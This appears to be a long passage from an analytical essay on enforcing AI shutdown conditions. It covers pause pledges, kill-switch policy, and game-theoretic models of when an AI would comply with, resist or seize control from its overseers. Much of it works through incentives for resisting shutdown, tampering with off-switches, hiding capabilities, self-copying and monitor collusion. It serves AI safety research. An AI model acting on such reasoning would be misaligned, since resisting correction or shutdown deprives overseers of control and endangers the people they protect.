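Schelling thought this sort of record could make a larger threat believable. Rivals and regulators now have some reason to expect that OpenAI will accept weeks of delay and abandon an unreleased model that misbehaves. They have much less reason to expect it to withdraw a model that earns billions, because it has never faced that choice.

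### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its framework for managing catastrophic risks. The original 2023 version, as quoted by PC Gamer, implied that the company would temporarily pause training if its models' abilities outran its capacity to follow its own safety procedures. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge.

The pledge was always weaker than it looked. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the research group GovAI, describes an escape clause in the earlier versions. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could do so if a rival had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

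When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) said that fixed thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

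Anthropic also said that it couldn't meet some of the stricter requirements alone. It cited a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". It added that governments had moved slowly and were putting competitiveness first. It argued that if it paused by itself, less careful developers could take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

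Williams and Freund report a further justification, that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Officials in the fifth year of the example above would have a similar incentive, and they wouldn't need to break their word openly. They could find that the AI hadn't quite crossed the threshold, and if the evidence was as ambiguous as Anthropic's, nobody could prove them wrong.

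Critics replied that the pledge was useful because keeping it would have hurt Anthropic. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic thought the risks were serious, and might have prompted others to act. Under the new policy, Anthropic could publicly report that the risk is unacceptably high and release the model anyway, and they don't expect such a report to have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They say that if the problem is that nobody can safely stop alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

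Even so, they came to see the change more favourably, partly because they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. Mowshowitz takes a similar but blunter view in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He writes that the company is basically giving up on hard commitments and will rely on arguments it finds reasonable, but he thinks breaking a commitment openly now is more honest than breaking it silently later.

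Anthropic kept some firm commitments, including its existing protections against help with chemical and biological weapons. It also says it will make a serious effort to match a rival's better safeguards if the cost is comparable. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks it should. But it would have that freedom without any policy, and a commitment device works by removing it. The change probably made Anthropic's account of its own intentions more accurate, but it gave everyone else less reason to expect a pause.

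### What the White House has promised

The federal government could deal with the competitive problem by binding every company at once, but so far it has preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The Associated Press also reported that he vowed never to "stifle" AI and that he had said a few days earlier that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

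The president's view matters because he could dismiss the Secretary who would give the order under the AI Kill Switch Act. A company might reasonably doubt that a Secretary serving this president would stop its best-selling model. It shouldn't rule that out, since the same administration cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models in June. But the administration did so because it feared people might misuse one company's products, and it has shown no similar willingness to slow the industry.

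### What a shutdown would cost

Axios reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's recurring revenue was close to $70 billion a year. If that is right, stopping all its models would cost it about $190 million in revenue a day. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives their executives another reason to avoid a long outage.

Shutting down a model would hurt its customers too. Anthropic has made Claude available to more than 276,000 employees of the accounting firm KPMG. Companies that large can usually afford to use several models. Smaller ones are more likely to depend on the same few, as Darren Guccione of the security company Keeper says in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*.

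Few firms seem ready for a shutdown. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, cited by ITPro, 79% had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. The survey was about firms' own shutdown switches, but a firm that has never practised stopping one agent probably hasn't practised working without all of them.

A shutdown would also harm some people who don't use AI at all, because some security work depends on Anthropic's Mythos models. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, writes that the Firefox team fixed 271 bugs in a single release, all found by an early version of Mythos. By late May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws across 281 open-source projects, but maintainers had fixed only 97. Krikorian concludes that there are too few people to sort and repair the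 flaws, which suggests that a short shutdown would do limited damage. A long one would leave defenders without the tool while attackers looked for the same flaws with other models.

A developer may not be free to use its switch on systems the military relies on. Krikorian quotes a Trump administration national-security memo under which no company should be able to "disable or degrade" such a system without the federal government's knowledge and approval. The rule makes sense as protection against a supplier abandoning soldiers during an operation, but if the AI itself became the danger, the developer's engineers might have to wait for permission from the people who depended on it most.

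### Making the threat easier to believe

A binding law can make backing down less attractive, as F does in the example. In an interview quoted by his office, Rep. Ted Lieu says his AI Kill Switch Act is urgent because advanced models are already hacking other companies. But ITPro reports that the Senate blocked an attempt in September to fast-track another proposal, the AI Emergency Button Act. OpenAI has asked California to require companies to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, which would give officials more evidence to act on.

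Lieu's bill would penalise a company that ignored an order, but it does nothing about an official who never gives one. Congress could require the Secretary, after certain incidents, either to order a suspension or to publish the reasons for not doing so, though this wouldn't guarantee a shutdown.

Another option is to give the decision to someone who doesn't lose money from a shutdown. Anthropic has taken a small step in this direction with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of its directors. Since 29 April the trust has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers the company chooses, but these powers don't let it stop a model. An outsider who could stop one would have a reason to stop harmless systems too, because they would be blamed for a disaster but lose nothing from a shutdown. Companies would therefore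 need a quick way to appeal.

Automatic triggers go further by removing the decision. They would also save time, which may be short. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents breached Hugging Face, and an automatic system could have acted on that alert at once.

The main drawback of automatic triggers is that they also act on false alarms. A false alarm that stops one agent might waste an afternoon's work, but one that stops all of OpenAI's models for a day would cost the company about $190 million. One such mistake a month would cost it about $2.3 billion a year. Hospitals and banks that used the models would have losses too. After a few such days, managers would be tempted to turn off the trigger, which would end the commitment.

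It therefore makes sense to automate the small stops first. A single agent or training run could stop automatically, but people would decide whether to shut down a whole model. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a reasonable compromise between automatic stops and human decisions, but September's delay suggests that it depends too much on staff acting in time. The system could instead pause the activity automatically after 30 minutes unless a named person had signed a statement that the alarm was false.

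Companies and governments can also make a shutdown cheaper by preparing for it. In ITPro's article, Guccione recommends that firms list the critical processes that use AI and plan how to keep them going without it. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio advises them not to depend on a single provider. In the earlier example, backups that covered 60% of the loss would reduce the fifth-year cost of a shutdown from $32 billion to $12.8 billion, so officials would again be willing to act. A year later, the cost with the same backups would be $25.6 billion and officials would no longer be willing, so the backups would have to improve as fast as dependence grew.

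If customers could easily switch to a rival's model as a backup, a government would find it easier to order a shutdown, but a developer would find it harder to pause voluntarily because it might lose those customers for good. The backup would also fail if the rival's model had the same dangerous flaw and officials had to stop both. A safer backup for a hospital might be an older, weaker model or a paper procedure that the staff still practise.

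## Would a more capable AI have reason to keep to the conditions?

It would, as long as people could probably catch and stop a violator and would probably leave a compliant AI alone. A simple inequality, meant only as an illustration, shows how the two depend on each other. Suppose an AI acts so as to keep running, values continued operation at V, and would gain g by crossing the threshold. Let r be the chance that people shut it down even though it complies, q the chance that they detect a crossing, and s the chance that they then succeed in shutting it down. If they do, the AI loses the gain from crossing as well. It complies if

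(1 − r)V ≥ (1 − qs)(V + g).

The earlier inequality used a single probability that violators would be shut down. This one separates detection from shutdown, because an AI can be able to hide from its overseers but not escape them, or the reverse. The three cases below use V = 100 and g = 50.

| Case | r | q | s | Complying is worth | Crossing is worth | Does the AI comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
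| Strong enforcement, reliable promise | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 90 | 42 | Yes |
| Weak enforcement, reliable promise | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 90 | 120 | No |
| Strong enforcement, unreliable promise | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 30 | 42 | No |

In the top row, the AI would comply even if crossing gained it 220. In the middle row, it would cross for anything above 12.5. With strong enforcement, the AI would still comply as long as people shut down compliant AIs no more than 58% of the time.

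Greater capability could make all of these numbers worse. An AI that conceals its ability lowers q, one that can copy itself lowers s, and one that could do more with its freedom has a larger g. If people respond by shutting down well-behaved AIs as a precaution, r rises too. The inequality also holds the numbers fixed, but both sides can expect them to change, which creates a separate problem.

### When one side is getting stronger

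Political scientists have long asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have divided. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, a 1995 paper by James Fearon, gave two main answers, which *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* summarises. States have private information about their own strength and resolve, and a reason to misrepresent it. They may also be unable to commit to a deal. Robert Powell later developed the point about commitment. The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies both answers to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*

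Suppose humans and an AI dispute resources worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a fight, and the fight would destroy a fifth of the total. Each side expects 40 from fighting, so any division that gives each more than 40 is better for both. They may still fight if they disagree about who would win. If humans put their chances at 90% and the AI puts its own at 60%, humans want at least 72 and the AI at least 48, which adds up to more than the 100 available. Goldstein expects such disagreements to be common, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, nobody has fought such a war, and many people may assume that an AI will always be docile.

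The commitment problem arises even if both sides know everything. Suppose they bargain twice, over 100 each time, and a fight destroys a fifth of whatever is still at stake. The winner takes the rest. Humans have a 90% chance of winning now but only a 10% chance later, because the AI is improving. If they fight now, they can expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 200, or 144, across both periods. If they wait, the AI could offer them the whole 100 in the first period. But in the second period it could expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 100, or 72, from fighting, so it wouldn't leave them more than 28. Waiting is therefore worth at most 128 to humans, which is less than the 144 they expect from fighting now, so they attack.

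The AI can expect only 16 from the early fight, and both sides would prefer a deal that gave humans 160 and the AI 40. But the deal would require the AI to hand over 60 in the second period, when it could do better by fighting, and humans know this when they decide whether to wait. The AI can work this out too, and Goldstein notes that the rising side may therefore strike first.

The speed of the shift in power matters a great deal. If the humans' chance of winning fell only to 70%, they could count on at least 56 in the second period, and a total of 156 would be enough to keep the peace. Goldstein cites Fearon's later argument that rational parties can often reach peaceful bargains when power shifts gradually. But Goldstein thinks AI is likely to shift power suddenly, because new abilities can appear abruptly as models grow and because AI can speed up AI research. He therefore recommends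 limiting how much capabilities increase.

Requiring an AI to accept a working off-switch shifts power to people, so the AI has to worry about what they will demand next. Goldstein compares this with the Golan Heights, where a bargain was very hard to reach because the high ground gives whoever holds it a military advantage. Present models can't refuse a switch, since developers have one before they start training. The problem would arise if people tried to negotiate a switch with an AI that already didn't need their permission.

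Goldstein also draws on Schelling's idea that enemies limit their wars at conspicuous lines, such as a coast. Conditions for an AI probably work better at such lines too. Both sides can recognise a breach of "No copy of the weights may leave the company", but "no excessive influence over users" is a matter of degree, so an AI could increase its influence a little at a time.

### When fighting pays

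*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models when an AI would gain by seizing control from people. In the model, the AI receives one unit of reward in each period that it runs. While people control it, they shut it down with a fixed probability per period. It can instead take control permanently in exchange for a one-time loss of reward, and the attempt always succeeds.

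Suppose an AI receives a reward of 1 each period, values each period's reward at 99% of the one before, and faces a 1% risk of shutdown per period under human control. Staying under human control is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50.25. Permanent control is worth 0.99 / (1 − 0.99), or 99, where the numerator is 0.99 because the rewards start one period later. The AI therefore fights if it loses less than about 48.75 by fighting. An AI that values each period at 90% of the one before would accept a loss of only about 3.7, even if the risk of shutdown were 10%. An AI that values each period at half the one before and faces a 50% risk wouldn't fight even if it lost nothing by fighting.

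In this model, an AI that cooperates still risks being shut down, so the model also shows how much a reliable promise is worth. If people cut the risk to the patient AI from 1% to 0.1%, staying under control would be worth about 91, and the AI would fight only if its losses from the fight were below about 8. If they cut the risk to zero, the AI would be worse off fighting, however small those losses were.

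The result also depends heavily on the assumption that a takeover always succeeds. If an attempt could fail, and failure ended the AI, then even an attempt with no other downside would be worthwhile only if its chance of success were above about 51%. People can therefore discourage the patient AI either by treating it reliably or by making a takeover likely to fail, and they don't need to do either perfectly.

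Saklakov then lets humans respond. They either trust the AI or shut it down pre-emptively, while the AI either cooperates or fights. Saklakov describes the payoffs in words, and the numbers below are invented to match, with the humans' payoff first.

| | AI cooperates | AI fights |
|---|---|---|
| Humans trust | 10, 10 | −100, 6 |
| Humans pre-empt | 2, 0 | −20, 1 |

This game has two equilibria. In the first, humans trust the AI and it cooperates. Fighting would cut the AI's payoff from 10 to 6, and pre-empting would cut the humans' payoff from 10 to 2. In the second, humans pre-empt and the AI fights. Trusting would cut the humans' payoff from −20 to −100, and giving in would cut the AI's from 1 to 0. Both sides prefer the peaceful equilibrium, but each has reason to keep the peace only if it expects the other to do so. With these numbers, humans should trust the AI only if they think the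 chance that it will fight is below about 9%.

If a successful takeover is worth 12 to the AI instead of 6, the AI fights whether or not humans trust it, so humans pre-empt and only the violent equilibrium remains. More generally, Saklakov finds that no stable peace exists if the AI loses nothing by fighting. If fighting would leave the AI worse off, peace is possible but not guaranteed, because humans may not know this. The result assumes that each side knows the other's incentives, and Saklakov admits that checking an AI's incentives may take too much computation.

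Conditional tolerance is supposed to let humans monitor the AI while it runs, but the game leaves this option out. Suppose monitoring gives humans an 80% chance of stopping a fight once it starts, and that they lose 20 when they stop it, the same as in a fight they had prepared for. Misplaced trust then loses them 36 on average instead of 100, so it makes sense for them to trust an AI that they think has up to a 33% chance of fighting. The AI's expected payoff from a surprise attack also falls, from 6 to 2. Good monitoring therefore gives humans more reason to trust the AI and gives the AI less reason to attack, but neither effect holds if the AI can evade it.

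### What people can withhold or destroy

An AI might also comply because it needs something that people supply. Mohseni studies how long this leverage lasts. He asks whether people will stay at least as well off as they were before AI. That question is broader than whether an AI will obey a shutdown rule, but the same leverage applies to both.

In his model, humans and the AI divide one unit of resources. Let θ be the AI's independence, the fraction of its output that it could produce without any human help. Let γ be the damage humans could do to it if bargaining failed, as a fraction of the most it could produce. Finally, let x be the share of resources that humans need to be as well off as before. His Proposition 1 shows that an AI that cares nothing for humans will leave them better off than before only if

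x < (1 − θ) + γ.

The term 1 − θ measures what the AI would lose if people stopped working with it, and γ measures what it would lose if they attacked it.

In Mohseni's illustration, humans need a third of the resources. If the AI could produce half its output alone, its dependence would be 0.5, and a deal would be possible even if humans couldn't hurt it. If it could produce 80% alone, its dependence would be 0.2, which is too little for a deal. If humans could also destroy a fifth of what the AI could produce, their total leverage would be 0.4, which is enough. But if the AI became ten times as productive and humans could still do only the same amount of damage, the share they could destroy would fall to 0.02 and their total leverage to 0.22, so a deal would no longer be possible.

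The AI's capability doesn't appear in the formula. An AI could be far more capable than people and still have reason to deal with them if it couldn't run its power stations or chip factories alone. Mohseni's pessimism comes from two assumptions, that an AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable and that the damage people can do shrinks relative to the AI's output. Both are plausible, and he gives reasons for them, but neither follows from the model.

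People may not get an acceptable deal even when one is possible. In Mohseni's example of rising capability, an acceptable deal exists until the AI is about 67% independent, but people fall below their old standard at about 34%, because the AI's bargaining power has grown and it no longer has to offer them as much.

Someone also has leverage over an AI only if they control something it can't get elsewhere. If five cloud companies would all rent it chips, one company's refusal makes little difference. The monitored data centres in MIRI's proposed treaty would give governments joint control of the chip supply, so they could refuse the AI together. Mohseni warns that the benefits may then go only to the people in control.

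### Binding the AI while it is weaker

In Proposition 5, the commitment problem becomes a decision about whether to continue developing AI. Humans and an AI reach an agreement in the first period. Humans can then halt development and keep that agreement, or continue and accept whatever the AI agrees to once it is stronger.

Suppose halting leaves humans with 60 and the AI with 20. Continuing would produce 200, but the AI would be strong enough to keep 160, leaving humans with 40. Humans would therefore halt, even though this loses 120 of extra output. If the AI could bind itself beforehand to leave them 70, they would continue, and it would get 130. Mohseni proves that if the AI can commit itself to such a division, humans halt only when no division after continuing would make one side better off than halting without making the other worse off.

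Caring about people can replace a binding commitment, but apparently only if the AI cares a great deal. Mohseni measures alignment as the weight, from 0 to 1, that the AI gives to the human payoff relative to its own goal. He calculated the outcome for a grid of possible second periods with different levels of AI independence and bargaining power. Humans halted wastefully in 65% of them when the AI's alignment was 0, 86% at 0.8, 43% at 0.99 and none at 0.998. The figure rises at first because a moderately aligned AI treats people so well in the first period that they have more to lose by moving on. These percentages depend on the choice of grid and on the assumption that the AI becomes 50 times as capable between periods, so they aren't forecasts.

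The result depends heavily on whether humans can still halt development, whether a halt would preserve the existing terms, and whether humans can recognize in time that they need to halt. If a capable AI hides its ability, as Mohseni's game about evaluations suggests it might, they could fail to halt in time. If one country halts but a rival continues, the halt won't preserve the terms for long.

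A device that binds the AI would have to keep working against an AI that may later be able to outthink whoever enforces it. Mohseni adds that the device's terms must themselves be bargained over, so people will get worse terms the longer they wait. This is a strong argument for settling the conditions early, while the AI still gains more from permission to continue than it could get by refusing.

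### When there are many AIs

A condition that one AI obeys may still fail if others profit by breaking it. In Proposition 7, AI variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave a share a to humans and misaligned ones leave nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability q and take away a fraction f of its resources. Misaligned variants spread whenever

f × q < a.

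Suppose aligned variants leave humans 20% of their resources, monitors catch 80% of misaligned variants, and each one caught loses half of its resources. Misaligned variants then lose 40% on average, which is more than the 20% aligned variants give up, so their share shrinks toward zero. If the monitors caught only 30%, the average loss would be 15%, and the misaligned variants' share would grow.

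Now suppose the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population and misaligned ones don't report anything. Detection then falls as the misaligned share grows. If monitors would catch 80% when all of them are aligned, the tipping point is a misaligned share of

1 − 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.8) = 50%.

When 40% of the AIs are misaligned, the average penalty is 24% and the misaligned share falls, but when 60% are misaligned, the penalty is 16% and the misaligned share grows until they take over. If the monitors' initial detection rate were 50% instead of 80%, the tipping point would be only 20%. Mohseni therefore recommends monitors from outside the population they watch. This is hard for developers because people can't read millions of logs, and the obvious choice to help them is another copy of the same model.

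The result depends on the assumption that variants which keep more resources spread faster. At present, developers decide which models to copy, and Mohseni counts their choices as sanctions too. A developer that deletes every violator it catches sets f to 1, so in this example it needs to catch only a little over 20% of them. The tipping point becomes a serious danger if AIs can buy their own computing power or copy themselves, or if customers prefer models that cut corners.

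### Rights, contracts and promises

Threats have little effect on an AI that expects to be ended anyway. Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib start from this point in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They argue that under present law, a company has every reason to switch off or retrain an AI whose goals differ from the company's.

They model the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, which is harder to solve than Saklakov's game because attacking is the better choice whatever the other side does. If neither side attacks, each gets 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

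Salib and Goldstein first consider giving AIs a right not to be needlessly turned off, deleted or given new goals. People could still make an AI work for them, but they would have to treat it better. An obedient AI might then get 1,500 and humans 3,500. The AI would obey because fighting people who exploit it would get it only 1,000.

This peace is fragile. Suppose attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, so humans who exploit an obedient AI have less to share with it. To keep the AI obedient, they must give it more than 1,000, which leaves them with less than 2,999. They would do better to leave an obedient AI alone and get 3,000, but the AI would then attack to get 3,999. With these payoffs, no version of the right solves the problem.

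Salib and Goldstein also doubt that people would respect the right for long. Humans lose whatever the right gives the AI, so they always have a reason to withdraw it, and the AI can foresee that. This is a serious objection to the promise in conditional tolerance, which is a limited version of the same right. The objection is weaker while a model is profitable, because people then give up nothing by letting it run, but it becomes stronger again when a better model makes the old one unprofitable.

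Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage. A company might offer an AI computing power for its own projects in return for a cancer cure. Both sides gain from such a trade, so neither has to rely on the other's generosity. Courts can also enforce many small contracts, so neither party has to stake its survival on a single one. Salib and Goldstein accept that a contract not to destroy each other would be worthless, because nobody would be left to sue if it were broken.

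Trade would therefore support the conditions indirectly, by giving the AI more to lose. In the weak-enforcement case in the opening table, the AI complies once V reaches 400, four times its original value. Property could provide some of that increase, but it could also let the AI buy chips, hire people and become more independent, which would reduce the leverage the trade was meant to preserve.

Courts could enforce these contracts only while the state was stronger than the AI. The AI would also have to trust human judges, and legislators who could repeal its rights. Salib and Goldstein limit their main argument to AIs of roughly human ability, with wide margins on either side, and set aside systems that could reliably overpower humanity. Suppose trade with people is worth 3 a year to an AI that values each year's trade at 99% of the previous year's. Peace is then worth 300 to it, so it wouldn't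 give up peace to seize 200. If it needs people less and the trade falls to 1 a year, peace is worth only 100, and it would give that up to seize the 200.

Anthropic's promise to keep the weights of its publicly released models is much easier to keep. Storing a file is cheap, so the company has little temptation to break the promise. But a model can't take Anthropic to court, and no outside body seems able to enforce the promise on its behalf. A new owner or a government order could also override it.

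Preservation can also weaken the threat if it covers AIs that violate the conditions. Let w again be the fraction of the value of continued operation that a stored AI keeps. In the top row of the opening table, complying is then worth 90 + 10w and crossing is worth 42 + 72w, so the threat stops working once w passes about 0.77. If w is 0.9, for example, the AI gets 99 by complying and 106.8 by crossing.

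People could get round this by preserving every model's weights but promising a restart only to models that had followed the rules. The earlier argument for preservation would still hold, because a model that revealed a dangerous ability could expect to run again after a review. A model that had attacked its monitors would have no such assurance. Someone would have to be able to enforce the promise, though, and a court or an independent trustee with a copy of the weights would be more convincing than the developer's word.

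A more generous promise would be never to end any AI permanently. People would archive each model and run it again from time to time on smaller machines, with longer and longer pauses. If civilisation lasted forever, the total running time would be infinite, so in theory a patient AI would lose nothing by accepting a shutdown. Each revival of an old model would also give the next model evidence that people keep their word.

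But an AI that discounts the future even slightly would lose a lot. For the patient AI in Saklakov's example, continuous operation is worth 100. If it instead ran for one period after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 periods, and so on without end, the series would be worth only about 6.3. The promise also can't be enforced, because nobody today can bind people in the 23rd century. And it would oblige them to restart models that earlier generations had stopped for being dangerous.

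All these promises lose value as an AI becomes more capable, because they matter most to an AI that needs people to run it. Once an AI can keep its own copies on machines that people can't reach, an offer to store its weights is worth nothing to it, however sincere the offer.

### If the AI wants little, needs people or has no goals

The case against mutual restraint assumes a fairly demanding AI. One with limited wants may gain so little by breaking the conditions that even weak enforcement is enough to deter it. In the middle row of the opening table, an AI with a g of 10 would comply. Mohseni accepts that this makes a large difference. Some of his simulations set high values for the AI's independence, its bargaining power and the cost of conflict to humans. In these, the typical alignment needed to keep people as well off as before was 0.984 if the AI's appetite for resources grew with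 its capability, and 0.511 if it didn't. He also grants that an AI that could get what it wanted without taking anything from people might leave them alone.

Limited wants don't remove the conflict over control, however. In another of his results, people value being able to correct the AI, and correction prevents it from reaching its goal. When the AI has almost all the bargaining power, people are better off than before only if its alignment is at least

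ρG / (ρG + c),

where ρ is how likely people are to use their control to correct it, G is how fully it achieves its goal, at most 1, and c is the weight that people put on control. If G is 1 and c is 0.5, the AI needs an alignment of about 0.17 when ρ is 0.1, but 0.5 when ρ is 0.5. Better oversight gives even a modest AI more reason to resist it.

An AI may also go on needing people for longer than its abilities suggest. Salib and Goldstein point to comparative advantage, the economic principle that it can be worthwhile to buy work from someone who is worse at it. An AI that could earn $1,000 an hour designing drugs would rather pay a person $50 for a job than spend an hour doing it itself. Mohseni replies that people's work has to be worth more than the resources they need, not just worth something, and that competition among workers can push its price down further. He gives the example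 of American horses and mules, most of which disappeared once tractors and motor vehicles could replace them. Unlike horses, people can vote, own the machines that might replace them and cut off those machines' power, so they have a better chance of keeping some leverage if they use these advantages in time.

Finally, an AI may have no goals of its own. V is then zero, and neither the threat nor the promise affects it. Claude Opus 4's behaviour in Anthropic's fictional replacement scenarios suggests that some models at least act as if they have such goals. If AI remains a tool, Mohseni says, the other party in the bargain is whoever controls it. A company facing the loss of its best product could tell the AI to do badly on a test or hide a copy of its weights, so the threat would have to deter the company's managers.

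## Can the condition be built into the AI itself?

It may be possible to build the condition into the AI, but nobody has yet shown how to do it in a powerful one. People need threats and promises because an AI might resist shutdown. If it never resisted, they could enforce any threshold without leverage over it. They would still have to notice when it crossed the threshold and then shut it down.

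Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid shutdown, so leaving out a survival instinct isn't enough. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An AI sent to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so disabling its off switch helps it do its job.

### An AI that asks first

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, found that uncertainty can remove this reason. In their game, an AI is trying to do what is best for a human but isn't sure whether its plan does that. It can carry out the plan without consulting the human, describe the plan and wait for the human to allow it or switch the AI off, or switch itself off.

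Suppose the plan is to reorganise a company's files. With probability p it is a good plan and brings a benefit g, and otherwise it does harm h. Switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth pg − (1 − p)h on average. If the AI waits and the human knows whether the plan is good, the human allows only a good one, so waiting is worth pg. Waiting therefore beats the better of the other two options by

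min(pg, (1 − p)h),

which is above zero whenever the plan could turn out either way. If p is 60% and g and h are both 10, acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 6. The AI gains 4 by leaving the switch alone, and nobody has to threaten it.

But the human's decision has to depend on the plan. If the human decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth only 1, and the AI would do better to act. An AI of this kind would therefore have less reason to accept a shutdown that gave it no information about its plan, such as one officials ordered to punish its developer.

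The incentive also shrinks as the AI becomes more confident. In the table below, g and h are still 10, and the third column is for a human who never makes a mistake. The last column gives the highest rate of human error at which waiting is still worthwhile, assuming the human errs equally often about good and bad plans.

| Chance that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Highest tolerable rate of human error |
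|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 9.98 | 9.99 | 0.1% |

When the stakes are equal, the AI should wait for the human only if the human makes mistakes less often than the AI does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic human, who errs mainly when little is at stake, but they also find that the AI may stop deferring if it is confident and the human is unreliable. For example, they say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

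Making the AI less certain would restore the incentive, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance, because an AI that is too uncertain will be too inefficient to be useful. For example, a company won't pay for an assistant that asks permission before opening every file.

### When the AI knows more than the human

The original game assumes that the human knows everything the AI knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues drop that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) and find that an AI may have reason to bypass even a perfectly rational human.

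In their example, a human wants to delete some files and asks an AI for help. The human knows whether the computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, but the AI doesn't. The AI has some code for the job and knows which version it suits, but the human doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs for both of them, and not running it is worth 0:

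| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the AI always waits for approval. On the old version, running unknown code is worth −1 on average, so the human refuses. On the new version it is worth 2, so the human agrees. The average over all four cases is (−1 + 5)/4, or 1.

The human and the AI can do better if the AI runs old-version code without asking and waits for approval only when it has new-version code. The human then knows that a request for approval means new-version code, and agrees only if the computer has the new version. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4, or 1.75. This policy is the best one for both of them, even though the AI sometimes bypasses the human.

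The AI could fix this by telling the human which code it has. The human would then run only matching code, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the AI can pass on everything it has observed, it can always leave the decision to the human. But they show that limited communication can make the AI defer less than it would with none. Giving the human more information, or the AI less, can have the same effect.

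If the AI already knows everything the human knows, it never needs to defer. This is worrying when the AI is more capable than the human, because an AI that has read all of a company's records can't pass them all on to a manager in a form she could use quickly. The more it knows that she doesn't, the less useful her approval may be to it.

In both games the AI bypasses the human only for the human's benefit. The games assume that the AI already shares the human's interests, which is most of what people want to be sure of. In practice, an overseer who finds a disabled switch can't easily tell whether the AI disabled it to help her or for some other reason.

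### Why a useful AI may interfere with the switch

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) considers the possibility that developers may fail to give an AI the right goals. He looks for a way to design an AI that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems about why this is difficult.

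| Theorem | Conditions on the AI | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| First | Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available. If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C. It thinks at least one step ahead. It prefers better odds of whatever it prefers. Moving probability between outcomes it is indifferent between makes no difference to it. It doesn't mind tampering with the button as such. | If it prefers to stay on, it tries to prevent the pressing of the button. If it prefers to be off, it tries to cause it. |
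| Second | The first two conditions above hold. It can also compare any two prospects, either preferring one or regarding them as exactly equal. | If it has no preference between two prospects, any improvement to one makes it prefer that one. |
| Third | The three conditions of the second theorem hold. It is indifferent between two lives with the same results at every step and the same time of shutdown. It will sometimes give up a result now for a bigger one later. | It will sometimes give up early results to prevent or cause a later shutdown. The more patient it is, the more it will give up. |

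The first theorem is close to common sense. Suppose the AI values staying on at 10 and shutting down at 4, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the shutdown button. Leaving the button alone is worth 7 on average to the AI. If tampering with the button cuts the chance to 10%, tampering is worth 9.4, so the AI tampers. The theorem assumes that tampering costs nothing, an assumption the third theorem relaxes.

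The second theorem explains why developers can't easily make the AI indifferent to shutdown. Thornley imagines an AI that makes from 0 to 5 discoveries in either a short life or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more discoveries to fewer in lives of the same length. If it is indifferent between a short life and a long life with three discoveries each, it must prefer a long life with four to the short life with three. It can therefore be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairs of a short life and a long one. In the other pairs, of which there are at least 30, it has a preference about shutdown and so a reason to interfere with the button.

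An AI may interfere with its shutdown even if it has to give up something it values to do so. Suppose it would rather make 101 discoveries tomorrow than 50 today, which takes only modest patience. If it expects a shutdown tonight, it will give up today's 50 discoveries to prevent the shutdown and make 101 tomorrow. Developers could make the AI less patient, and in Saklakov's model an impatient AI also had less to gain from seizing control. But a less patient AI is generally less useful, because it neglects work that takes time to produce results.

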